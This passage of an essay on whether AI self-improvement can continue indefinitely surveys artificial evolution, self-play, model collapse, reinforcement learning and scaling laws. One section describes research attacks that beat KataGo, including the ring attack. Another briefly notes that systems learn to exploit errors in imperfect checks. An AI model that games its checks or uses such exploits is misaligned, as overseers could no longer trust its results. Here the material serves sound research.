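Avida, which Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and Titus Brown developed in 1993, gives each program its own simulated processor and lets experimenters reward useful computations with extra running time. In 2003 Lenski, Ofria and two colleagues rewarded nine logical operations, with larger rewards for harder ones. The hardest, which compares two numbers digit by digit, evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When the researchers rewarded only that operation, it evolved in none of 50. The populations that evolved it had built on easier operations,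 which the researchers had chosen to reward.

Both systems eventually level off. According to *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, the usual explanation is that the programs quickly adapt to a fairly simple environment and exhaust its possibilities. An Avida population that performs all nine operations can still become faster, but it gets no reward for performing a tenth. Experimenters can add harder tasks, but further progress then depends on people continuing to add them.

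In nature, organisms form part of one another's environment, so the conditions keep changing without outside help. Hosts and parasites in Tierra also adapted to each other, but Tierra still levelled off. *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) notes that most systems of this kind are also limited because they build organisms from a fixed set of elementary parts in a very constrained world, and evolution can't change either the parts or the world.

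### Tests for open-ended evolution

Researchers call evolution open-ended if it keeps producing new forms and doesn't halt at some best or stable state, a definition that *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* takes from Tim Taylor. In 1998, Mark Bedau and colleagues proposed statistics to test for it. These statistics track the components of a system, which might be genes, whole programs or, in the fossil record, families of animals. A component builds up "activity" for as long as it persists. Researchers then subtract the activity expected by chance, which they can estimate by running a copy of the system with random selection.

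A system shows unbounded evolution if new adaptive activity keeps appearing indefinitely and the number of kinds of component, their average activity, or both keep growing. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* reports that Tierra and the similar system Echo fail this test, while the fossil record of roughly the past half-billion years clearly passes.

Alastair Channon reported in 2001 that his system Geb had passed the test, and in 2003 that it had also passed a stricter version. In Geb, simulated creatures controlled by evolving neural networks fight and reproduce on a grid. Nobody sets them a task, so a creature's success depends on the others around it.

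Even if a system passes the test, a finite run can't show that new activity will never stop. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) regards the test as the best available but argues that it may need refinement because it ignores how new activity arises. The test could miss a distinction that is crucial to the induction premise, since a system that endlessly recombines old parts could score as well as one in which each advance builds on earlier ones.

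In 2019, Channon examined whether Geb's most complex creatures could become more complex without limit. Complexity approached a ceiling when he enlarged only the world or only the maximum size of the creatures' neural networks. It kept rising when he enlarged both, but only logarithmically. If that pattern continues, each equal gain in complexity requires multiplying the size of both the world and the networks by the same factor again, and the extra computing power has to come from outside the simulation.

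Later tests measure several properties separately instead of giving a single verdict. The MODES toolbox, which Emily Dolson and colleagues published in 2019, measures whether a population continues to change, produce new forms, become more complex and support a variety of ways of life. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, and none of them measures intelligence. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) still describes most artificial evolutionary systems as reaching plateaus in complexity.

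### Search guided by language and vision models

Recent work uses trained models to identify what is new or to propose changes. In a 2025 article, Akarsh Kumar and colleagues describe ASAL, a system that searches simulated worlds using a model trained on images and captions. ASAL can look for worlds that match a description in words, for a varied collection of worlds, or for a world that keeps changing into something the model represents as different from everything before. Earlier researchers had to define novelty with a formula or judge it by eye.

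This kind of novelty has a limit as long as the vision model stays fixed. The model turns each image into a point on a sphere with a fixed number of dimensions. Only finitely many points on such a sphere can all be at least a given distance apart, so a world can produce only finitely many images that differ from each other by that much, though the number may be enormous. Going beyond that limit would require replacing the model or training it further. A high score also means only that the model places the images far apart, which can happen without the world containing anything more capable.

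Language models can replace random mutation. In Digital Red Queen, which Kumar and another group of colleagues presented in January 2026, a language model rewrites programs that compete for control of a simulated computer in Core War, the game that inspired Tierra. Random changes ruin most programs, but a language model can make changes that are likely to work. Each new program has to defeat all its predecessors, so the task gets harder without people adding new problems. Avida and searches such as AlphaEvolve instead score programs on problems that people have set.

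Over many rounds, the programs got better at beating human-written opponents that the search had never used. But programs from separate runs also came to behave more alike, as if approaching the same all-purpose strategy. The language model that designed the programs stayed the same throughout, so it did not improve as they got better at Core War.

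## Self-play and learning from a system's own output

Unlike the language model in Digital Red Queen, a self-play system improves by training on games against itself. A stronger player produces better games for the next round of training, which resembles the step that Good's argument repeats. Self-play has taken programs from random moves to far beyond the best human players. Language models can also train on their own output, but the results have been much more mixed.

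### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from the rules alone. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a neural network that takes a board position and estimates the probability of each possible move and who will win. A search procedure improves on the network's choice by simulating moves that could follow, concentrating on those that the network rates highly and those that have worked well so far. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds.

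Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network gives move A a probability of 40% and move B only 10%. The search finds that A leads to trouble and spends 1,200 of its 1,600 simulations on B, so it recommends B with a probability of 75%. When the game is over, training moves the network's probability for B towards 75% and its estimate of the winner towards the actual result. It does this by reducing the quantity

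l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖².

Here z is the result of the game (+1 for a win and −1 for a loss), v is the network's estimate of it, and π(a) and p(a) are the probabilities that the search and the network assign to move a. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small. The next search starts from better guesses, so it can again improve on the network, and the cycle repeats.

After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with the search and 3,055 without it. On this scale, a player with a 200-point lead wins 75% of games. The World Economic Forum (2017) put the best human player, Ke Jie, at about 3,700.

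Silver and Hassabis (2017) write in *AlphaGo Zero* that each iteration improves the system "by a small amount". These gains shrank over the 40 days. The daily gains are approximate because the table combines the final ratings of earlier AlphaGo versions with the dates on which AlphaGo Zero reached their level. These dates are also traced in Tom's Hardware's *AlphaGo Zero Learns To Play Go From Scratch With No Human Data*.

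| Time in training | Level reached | Rating | Average daily gain since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 3 days | AlphaGo Lee, which beat the champion Lee Sedol | 3,739 | |
| About 21 days | AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 | 62 |
| 40 days | Final version | 5,185 | 17 |

The flattening is partly due to the logarithmic Elo scale. On the underlying scale of playing strength, the last 19 days added more than the previous 18, although the percentage gain was much smaller.

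AlphaGo Zero's training also required a minimum gain. A new version of the network replaced the best one so far only if it won 55% of the games between them, which corresponds to a lead of about 35 Elo points. Like Chalmers's δ, this rule sets a minimum size for each gain but can't guarantee another gain.

The next program, AlphaZero, dropped this test and kept updating one network. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports its results in chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. With 5,000 specialised chips generating games, AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after 4 hours and the champion shogi program Elmo in under 2. In matches of 100 games, it beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. Against the version of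 AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days, it won 60 games and lost 40.

AlphaZero mastered several games with one method, but it needed a separate network for each. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess can't play Go well. DeepMind's researchers also designed the search and the training procedure, and neither changed as the networks improved.

### Hex and the ceiling of perfect play

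Nobody knows how far AlphaGo Zero is from perfect play, because Go is too complex to solve. In Hex, a board game where each player tries to connect two opposite sides, the program MoHex can play perfectly on boards up to 9×9. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) used MoHex to study what happens when self-play reaches perfect play.

Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes with a version of AlphaZero, on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and saved 2,800 snapshots of them during training. He had the snapshots play each other and tested the best ones against MoHex. On every board, the best Elo rating for a given amount of computing power followed the same pattern. Small amounts gave no improvement over random play, then each tenfold increase added about 500 points until the rating reached that of perfect play and stayed there.

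The gains showed no sign of running out before they reached the ceiling. A lead of 500 points means odds of about 18 to 1, so ten times the computing power increased playing strength roughly 18-fold. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports a similar relationship for Connect Four and Pentago. Such a steady trend is little help in predicting when it will end, because the game, not the learning method, sets the limit.

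A larger board raises the ceiling. Jones found that each extra row and column adds about 500 points to the distance between random and perfect play, but multiplies the computing power needed for perfect play by seven. Training on a 9×9 board took just under three hours on one graphics card. If training time kept rising by the same factor, training on a 19×19 board would take nearly 100,000 years on the same card. A player trained on 9×9 also never encounters a larger board, so someone has to supply it.

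A system can also use computing power to search longer during a game. Jones found that ten times as much training could replace about fifteen times as much search with no loss of strength. The maximum strength is the same whether the computing power goes into training or search.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

An Elo rating predicts results well only if strength is transitive, meaning that a player who beats a second player also tends to beat anyone the second player beats. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard counterexample. Theorists have proved that idealised versions of self-play approach a strategy that no opponent can exploit, so one might expect a superhuman Go program to have few weaknesses that let lower-rated players beat it.

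Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). They trained an attacker only on games against a fixed copy of KataGo, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo's mistakes. Their first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. Training this attacker took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo.

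They then fixed this weakness and trained a new attacker. It led KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe, and then captured the group. The attacker won all 1,048 games against the repaired program when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than any human. Against the original program, the attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Yet the attacker loses to amateurs, and human experts have learned to use the same method against KataGo.

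Adding the weakness to the training data gave KataGo only limited protection. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried to repair KataGo with nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo then trained against it. The final version beat every earlier attacker, but the ninth attacker still won 42% of games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the repaired program, won 81% at 512 positions. KataGo's developers had also added examples of the ring attack to its training, but another new attacker beat their May 2024 version in 56% of games at 65,536 positions.

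Tseng and colleagues also built a Go program with a different type of neural network, and ring attacks beat it too. They hypothesize that self-play is a likely cause, since a program that only plays opponents with the same blind spots has little chance to discover them. KataGo is still far better than people at ordinary Go, but the experiments show that a program can improve by thousands of points and still have a weakness that a beginner could correct after one explanation. If each machine in Chalmers's sequence judged its successor only by playing against it, a weakness like this could pass from one generation to the next.

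### Language models trained on their own text

The rules of Go determine who won, no matter how badly the players understood the game. A language model that trains on its own text has no such rules to judge its output, and it may get worse. Researchers call this decline model collapse.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published the best-known experiment in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model, with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. They divided the articles into short blocks and used the model to generate a continuation of each one, which produced an artificial data set as large as the original. They trained the next model on that set, used it to generate another, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about church architecture led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept 10% of the original data in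 each training set, performance fell only slightly.

One cause of model collapse is that rare phrases disappear. If a phrase has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the model writes 1,000 phrases, there is a 37% chance that it never appears. If it doesn't appear, a successor that learns only from those phrases cannot recover it. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes collapse mainly to this progressive loss of information about the real data.

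Errors also accumulate. Suppose a model has to learn one number, the average of some real measurements, and each generation estimates it from a batch of data that the previous generation produced. Each batch introduces an independent error with a variance of 1. If every generation discards the old data, the variances add up, reaching 100 after 100 generations. If every generation keeps all earlier data, the *n*th batch is only 1/*n* of the total, so it adds a variance of 1/*n*². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65.

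*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse no longer occurs when synthetic data accumulate alongside the real data. However, *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one study in which collapse persists even with real data in the mixture, and another which argues that accumulation only delays it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* notes that researchers use "model collapse" in different senses, which may explain part of the disagreement. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that a model trained on accumulated data can stay within a fixed distance of its original quality and still be worse than one trained only on real data.

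In the example with the average, even the best policy only limits how much the estimate worsens, and no later generation has a better estimate than the first. Preventing collapse is therefore much less than the induction premise needs. Fresh real data can improve the estimate, but that improvement comes from the data, not from the system's own output.

A model trained on its predecessor's output can improve on that predecessor if the output is checked first, even imperfectly. Suppose a model answers 30% of a set of problems correctly, and a checker accepts 90% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, the checker accepts 27 correct and 14 wrong, so 66% of the accepted answers are correct. Yunzhen Feng and colleagues found in 2024 that even imperfect checkers could prevent collapse in a mathematical task and in summarising news articles.

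### Zenil's argument for a limit

Zenil (2026) argues in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* that collapse rules out an intelligence explosion through training on a system's own output. In his model, each new system trains on a mixture of new real data (a share α) and the current system's output (the remaining 1 − α). If α stays constant and the system can represent any mixture perfectly, the gap between its output and the real data is multiplied by 1 − α each round. With α at 10%, 22 rounds remove about 90% of the gap.

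Zenil thinks that an explosion requires α to fall towards zero, because the system must eventually rely on itself. He then derives that the system's output becomes less varied, because each finite sample misses some possibilities, and that its average drifts in a random walk, because nothing corrects it against reality. He adds that a system that learns only from its own output can't gain information about the world. This follows from the data-processing inequality, the theorem that processing a signal never adds information about its source.

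The mathematics depends on several assumptions that a designer could change. The random walk assumes equal error in each round. If each generation produced twice as much data as the last, the variances in the example would be 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and their sum would never exceed 2. Zenil's model also takes all its synthetic data from the latest system. When old data accumulate instead, the share of real data still falls towards zero, but the total error stays below 1.64.

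A system can become more capable while its output becomes less varied. An untrained Go network spreads its probability over hundreds of moves, and training concentrates it on a few good ones. A system can also improve without new information about the world, as AlphaZero did after starting with only the rules of each game.

Zenil accepts that self-play works where a game engine or compiler provides an exact check, so his limit doesn't apply to games, formal mathematics or much of programming. He argues that no perfect check exists for open-ended reasoning, and that systems learn to exploit the errors in imperfect checks. This is a serious practical problem, but Feng's results suggest that an imperfect check can still be useful.

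The most important assumption for the induction premise is that an AI independent of people is also independent of outside data. An AI that runs laboratory experiments could receive new facts in every round without human help, so α need not fall. A later version of Zenil's paper gives this distinction more weight. It drops the claim that language models can only rearrange what they have learned, and focuses instead on whether a proposal "survives a test whose outcome is not fixed by the model's own current beliefs".

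### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Developers now train language models with automatic checks on a large scale. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, a program checks the final answer or runs the code, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this gives a model new abilities or makes it better at using those it already has.

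Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Suppose a model solves problem A in 5% of attempts and problem B in 1%, and after training it solves A in 90% and B in none. Its average success rate with one attempt per problem rises from 3% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the rate falls from about 96% to 50%, because the original model would almost always solve A at least once and would solve B at least once 92% of the time, while the trained model never solves B.

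Yue and colleagues found this pattern across several families of models. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original versions, called base models, overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On a set of mathematics problems called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9% at 128 attempts. As training continued, success with one attempt kept rising while success with 256 attempts fell.

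Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest problems it had solved in one school mathematics set, and found at least one valid solution for 24. Guessing is even less likely to succeed in programming, where an answer must pass a series of tests. The researchers also found that distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, could extend the range of problems the learning model solved.

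Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia replied in May 2025 that the training had been too short and too narrow. In their ProRL study, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. The trained model outperformed its starting version over a wide range of *k* and solved some tasks that the starting version had failed in every attempt. The gains were largest on tasks where the starting version had been weakest. On some mathematics problems that it already handled well, success with many attempts stayed level or fell, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted.

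*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports a method that raised success rates with both 1 and 256 attempts in three model families. The method finds problems at the edge of a model's ability, provides guidance from a teacher, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what the model has learned. But the teacher supplies outside knowledge, so this result fits the finding about distillation and doesn't show that a model can extend its range alone.

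By mid-2026, the evidence no longer supported the general claim that reinforcement learning can't add abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* still describes the usual methods as often making existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. The results seem to depend on the length of training, the variety of tasks and the strength of the starting model. Yue and colleagues tested models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, so their findings may not carry over to the largest systems.

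The difference between new and improved abilities also matters less in long tasks. If a task has ten steps and a model succeeds at each with a probability of 5%, it completes the task about once in ten trillion attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds 35% of the time. Unless something checks each step separately, nobody would ever see the first model finish. Making existing skills reliable can therefore produce an ability that is new for every practical purpose, but it can't raise any step above 100%. (How performance in this kind of training rises with computing power is a separate question.)

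### Self-play for language models

Reinforcement learning of this kind normally relies on problems collected by people. In self-play, a language model also sets the problems. In Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues presented in May 2025, one model invents small programming tasks and solves them. A Python interpreter runs the code to find the correct answers. The model improved at both programming and mathematics without any problems written by people.

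R-Zero, from Chengsong Huang and colleagues in August 2025, works without a code interpreter. It makes two copies of a model. One learns to write questions for which the other's most common answer comes up in about half its attempts. The other learns to answer them, treating its most common answer as correct. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the average score in mathematics rose by about 6.5 points over three rounds, with most of the gain in the first. As the questions got harder, the share of answers treated as correct that were actually correct fell from 79% to 63%, so the model trained on more of its own mistakes.

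SPICE (Bo Liu and colleagues, October 2025) gives the copy that sets the questions access to a large collection of documents that the other copy can't see. The documents supply facts that neither copy could have produced reliably, and they allow answers to be checked against a source outside the model.

Methods without a reliable check tend to stop improving early. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models which revise their own text usually stop improving within a few rounds and often fail to correct their mistakes. It concludes that current self-improvement "consistently saturates". That conclusion fits self-revision, but it is too broad for systems with a reliable check, such as AlphaGo Zero, which was still improving after 29 million games.

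In all these cases, gains last as long as a check outside the learner keeps supplying new information. If the check returns only pass or fail, each attempt provides at most one bit on average, and only when the learner has an even chance of success. At a 1% chance of success, the average is 0.08 bits, and a learner that always succeeds or always fails gets no information. This helps to explain why self-play suits two-player games, since an equally strong opponent keeps the result uncertain as both players improve. On a small Hex board, that uncertainty ends when both players play perfectly, because the first player then always wins.

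Formal mathematics has no comparable ceiling, because there are always harder theorems and a program can check a proof of any of them. But a learner that proves a theorem once in a million attempts gets almost no information from each attempt. It needs a supply of problems that are hard but within reach, which a proof checker doesn't provide. The claim that a model can keep finding such problems for itself, at every level of difficulty, is a narrower form of the induction premise.

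## Training larger models on more data and computing power

A language model can learn from text that people have already written, so it doesn't have to find its own problems. In this training, called pretraining, a neural network predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in a passage. Developers can improve the predictions by enlarging the network or giving it more text, and both take more computing power. The gains are regular enough that a short formula can predict them.

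A scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to many training runs and use to predict a model's error from its size and the amount of training data. Whether such a law supports the induction premise depends on whether the curve continues beyond the models used to fit it, whether lower error means more intelligence, and whether developers can keep increasing model size and training data. The evidence on each of these questions is different, though people often treat them as one.

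### The 2022 law and its constants

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

- L is the model's error, usually called its loss. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 14% would have a loss of about 1.97.
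- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. The term A/N^a is the extra error that comes from the network's limited size.
- D is the number of training tokens. The term B/D^b is the extra error that comes from limited training on limited text.
- E is the loss of an ideal predictor, and it should equal the entropy of natural text, meaning its inherent unpredictability. Many words could follow "Her favourite colour is", and no amount of training will show which one the writer chose.
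- A, B, a and b are constants that the researchers estimate from the training runs.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) re-estimated the constants published by Hoffmann's team, using 240 of the original training runs, which they reconstructed from the colours of the points in a published chart. The original constants fitted these runs poorly. Hoffmann's team later confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. The error had also made their margins of uncertainty far too narrow. Margins that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

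| | 2022 estimate | 2024 re-estimate |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| a | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| b | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Computing power needed to halve L − E | 88 times as much | 49 times as much |

These constants describe one family of models and one collection of text, so they are now mainly of historical interest, but the form of the law is still widely used.

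### The cost of halving the error

A developer can halve the reducible part of the error, which is the part above E, by halving both of the other terms. With the 2024 constants, this takes 2^(1/0.3478), or 7.3, times as many parameters and 2^(1/0.3658), or 6.7, times as much text. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so the computing power needed rises by a factor of about 49 (7.3 × 6.7).

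Hoffmann's team used their results to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table applies the 2024 constants to Chinchilla and to hypothetical successors, each with half the reducible error of the model before it.

| Computing power | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.157 | 1.974 |
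| 49 times as much | 510 billion | 9.3 trillion | 0.078 | 1.896 |
| 2,400 times as much | 3.8 trillion | 62 trillion | 0.039 | 1.856 |
| 116,000 times as much | 28 trillion | 410 trillion | 0.020 | 1.837 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 | 1.817 |

The loss therefore cannot fall below E. Even unlimited resources would reduce it by only 8% and raise the typical (geometric mean) probability of a correct token from 13.9% to 16.2%. The successive improvements halve each time, from 0.078 to 0.039 to 0.020, like the shrinking gains in McDermott's objection to Chalmers.

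The floor depends on the choice of measure, though. If we score each model by 1/(L − E) instead, the score doubles with every row and grows without limit. We therefore need evidence beyond a floor on the loss to know whether intelligence stops rising.

The exact value of the floor, E, is also unknown. The two estimates differ by 0.12, about four-fifths of the reducible error that Chinchilla had left according to the later estimate.

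### Whether the curve continues

Scaling laws can predict the loss of models much larger than those used to fit them. In particle physics, for example, *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to small training runs and predicted the loss of five larger models. The largest used 113 times as much computing power as any run in the fit, and all five predictions were correct to within 1%.

Because the curve is nearly flat close to the floor, even a small error in the predicted loss means a large error in the computing power needed to reach it. In the second row of the table, where the loss is about 1.90, a 1% error in the predicted loss corresponds to an almost fivefold error in computing power.

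Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and searched for curves that fitted each set at least as well as the one the standard procedure found. They then extended these curves to 300 times the largest training budget. The resulting estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 for one set and 146 for another. Poor optimisation caused part of the difference, but better fitting wouldn't remove all of it. In a set of artificial data, estimates from two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75.

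The exact shape of the curve is also in doubt. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted 221 language models with up to 4 billion parameters and predicted the loss of 24 larger ones. A plain power law's predictions were off by 1.92% on average, or 1.34% when the fit excluded the small models with the highest loss. A more flexible curved formula's predictions were off by 0.79%. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) is fairly optimistic that careful tuning can reveal scaling laws even in models with a few million parameters, but it advises caution in extrapolating them.

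A scaling law is thus a good forecasting tool over a moderate range but a poor one over many orders of magnitude, and it isn't a guarantee over any range. In its account of deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise treats a scaling law as a local empirical model because different experiments produce different slopes.

### Whether lower error means more intelligence

Small reductions in loss can accompany large gains on tasks. Training Chinchilla took about as much computing power as training Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters but much less training text. With the 2024 constants, the formula gives a loss of 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla, a difference of 1.3%. Yet Chinchilla answered 67.5% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, and beat Gopher by more than 7 percentage points.

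One reason is that the loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens reveal little about reasoning. Suppose that one token in 1,000 is the answer to a hard question, and that a better model raises the probability of these answers from 1% to 90%. The average loss falls by only 0.0045. A model could lower its loss by the same amount by learning more about punctuation.

There is also evidence that lower loss leads to greater skill after further training. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models on records of human chess games, then used reinforcement learning to teach them to solve chess puzzles. Once every model had received the same large amount of reinforcement learning, ranking them from lowest to highest loss on the games gave almost the same order as ranking them from most to fewest puzzles solved (a correlation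 of 0.99). A language model with 1 billion parameters showed a similar pattern in mathematics.

These results make it reasonable to treat loss as a rough guide to ability among models of the same kind, but they don't show how much ability a given drop in loss adds. The floor E also doesn't mark the human level, since predicting a text can be harder than writing it. For example, a scientist can report the result of an experiment after observing it, but a model that predicts the result has to work it out.

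Thorstad uses scaling laws to argue against the proportionality thesis. He argues that the leading laws predict less than even the proportional growth that Chalmers needs. He cites the law that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, which sets no lower limit on the loss. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives its exponent for computing power as 0.050, so 10% more computing power lowers the loss by about 0.5%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing power.

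Scaling laws are strong evidence that a developer who only adds computing power gets much less than proportionate improvements in loss. They bear less directly on the proportionality thesis because they relate training budget to loss for a fixed design, whereas the thesis relates a designer's intelligence to that of the best system it can design. To apply them to the thesis, we would also need to know how intelligence depends on loss, and whether a more intelligent designer would just add computing power or find a better design.

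Thorstad also points out that, under scaling laws, a single input can become a bottleneck. If Chinchilla's training text stayed at 1.4 trillion tokens, then by the 2024 constants even an infinitely large network would have a loss of 1.892. A network only 7.3 times Chinchilla's size, trained on 6.7 times as much text, would do almost as well, with a loss of 1.896.

### Reinforcement learning and its ceiling

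Reinforcement learning follows a different curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of GPU time on training runs, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters that learned to solve mathematics problems. For a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems, they fitted the formula

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B).

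A and B have new meanings here. R is the share of attempts that succeed on similar problems held back from training, and R₀ is its starting value. C is the computing power spent on reinforcement learning, M is the value of C that produces half of the total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. A is the ceiling that R approaches as C grows.

Suppose a model starts with a success rate of 30%, its ceiling is 61%, B is 2, and half of the gain takes 2,000 GPU-hours. The model succeeds 45.5% of the time after 2,000 GPU-hours, 54.8% after 4,000, 59.2% after 8,000 and 60.5% after 16,000. The success rate forms an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of computing power.

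Khatri and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a training run, and the model's performance stayed close to the predicted curve up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

The ceiling depends on the training recipe, and changing the recipe can move it. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 by reducing small numerical mismatches between the program that generated answers and the program that learned from them. Larger batches of problems and longer answers also raised the ceiling. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and surpassed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning. Other changes, such as different ways of averaging the results, mostly affected how quickly a model approached its ceiling.

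Some changes don't fit neatly into either group. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) lists arithmetic precision among the changes that mainly affect speed. In Khatri's final recipe, which combined many improvements, going back to the less precise arithmetic made little difference to the smaller model but hurt the larger one.

Estimates of the ceiling also need long training runs. Shen and colleagues point out that the curve flattens only very late, and most of their own runs were too short to show where. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that the reliability of such forecasts depended on the mix of training problems and the subject tested.

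This research shows why the limit of one method need not be the limit of a series of methods. A developer using the less precise arithmetic would have approached 0.52 and might have concluded that reinforcement learning could produce no further gains, but the better recipe passed that level. Chalmers expects new methods to keep passing the limits of earlier ones.

But the curve for one recipe does not predict the curve for the next. People found the improvements in this case, and the formula does not imply that another one exists or that it would raise the ceiling by as much. The success rate also cannot exceed 1, so a rise from 0.52 to 0.61 leaves room for only four more of that size. Measuring any further progress would require someone to supply harder problems.

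### Data, power and chips

Each halving of the reducible error takes 6.7 times as much text, and the supply of human writing is limited. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports projections that publicly available text won't be enough to sustain the current growth of training.

Developers can train a model on the same text more than once. According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), a 2023 study found that up to four passes over a text are almost as good as new text. Further passes bring useful gains until about the sixteenth, and passes after the 40th bring none. Four passes are therefore worth almost four times as much text, which is not enough for even one halving.

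Another option is to have a language model write or rewrite training text. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) describes several attempts. In one study of over a thousand models, the best mixtures of natural and rephrased text were about 30% rephrased, while rephrased text alone did worse than natural text. In another, the gains from artificial mathematics texts levelled off at around 300 billion tokens. In a third, a model with 3 billion parameters benefited from rewritten text even though the rewriting model was trained on the same collection it rewrote. Synthetic text can therefore extend a limited supply, but these results give no reason to think it can do so indefinitely.

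The study of mixtures also projected that some mixtures would reach a lower floor than natural text alone. If the floor came only from the unpredictability of the test text, changing the training text couldn't lower it. The E in a fitted curve may therefore include loss caused by shortcomings of the training method, which a better method could remove.

Electricity is a limit too. If a developer trains a model in a data centre drawing one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, halving the reducible error with the same chips and training time would take 49 gigawatts. Halving it again would take about 2,400 gigawatts, around two-thirds of the world's average electricity generation. Longer training runs, more efficient chips and better algorithms would all reduce these figures, but a developer who relied only on building more data centres would soon have to stop.

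More efficient chips are getting harder to make. Thorstad cites an economic study that found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling only because companies spent far more on research. The best chips now have transistors about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new factory costs billions of dollars.

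Even if a scaling law holds exactly, these limits could stop progress by making the next step unaffordable. They would matter less if revenue or savings from the models were enough to pay for their successors, but a scaling law doesn't include either possibility.

### A steady trend in overall progress

A scaling law describes one training recipe, while actual progress combines larger models, better data, reinforcement learning and new designs. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the 2024 re-estimate, tracks the combined result with its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index merges each model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, so models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. Epoch reports that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024.

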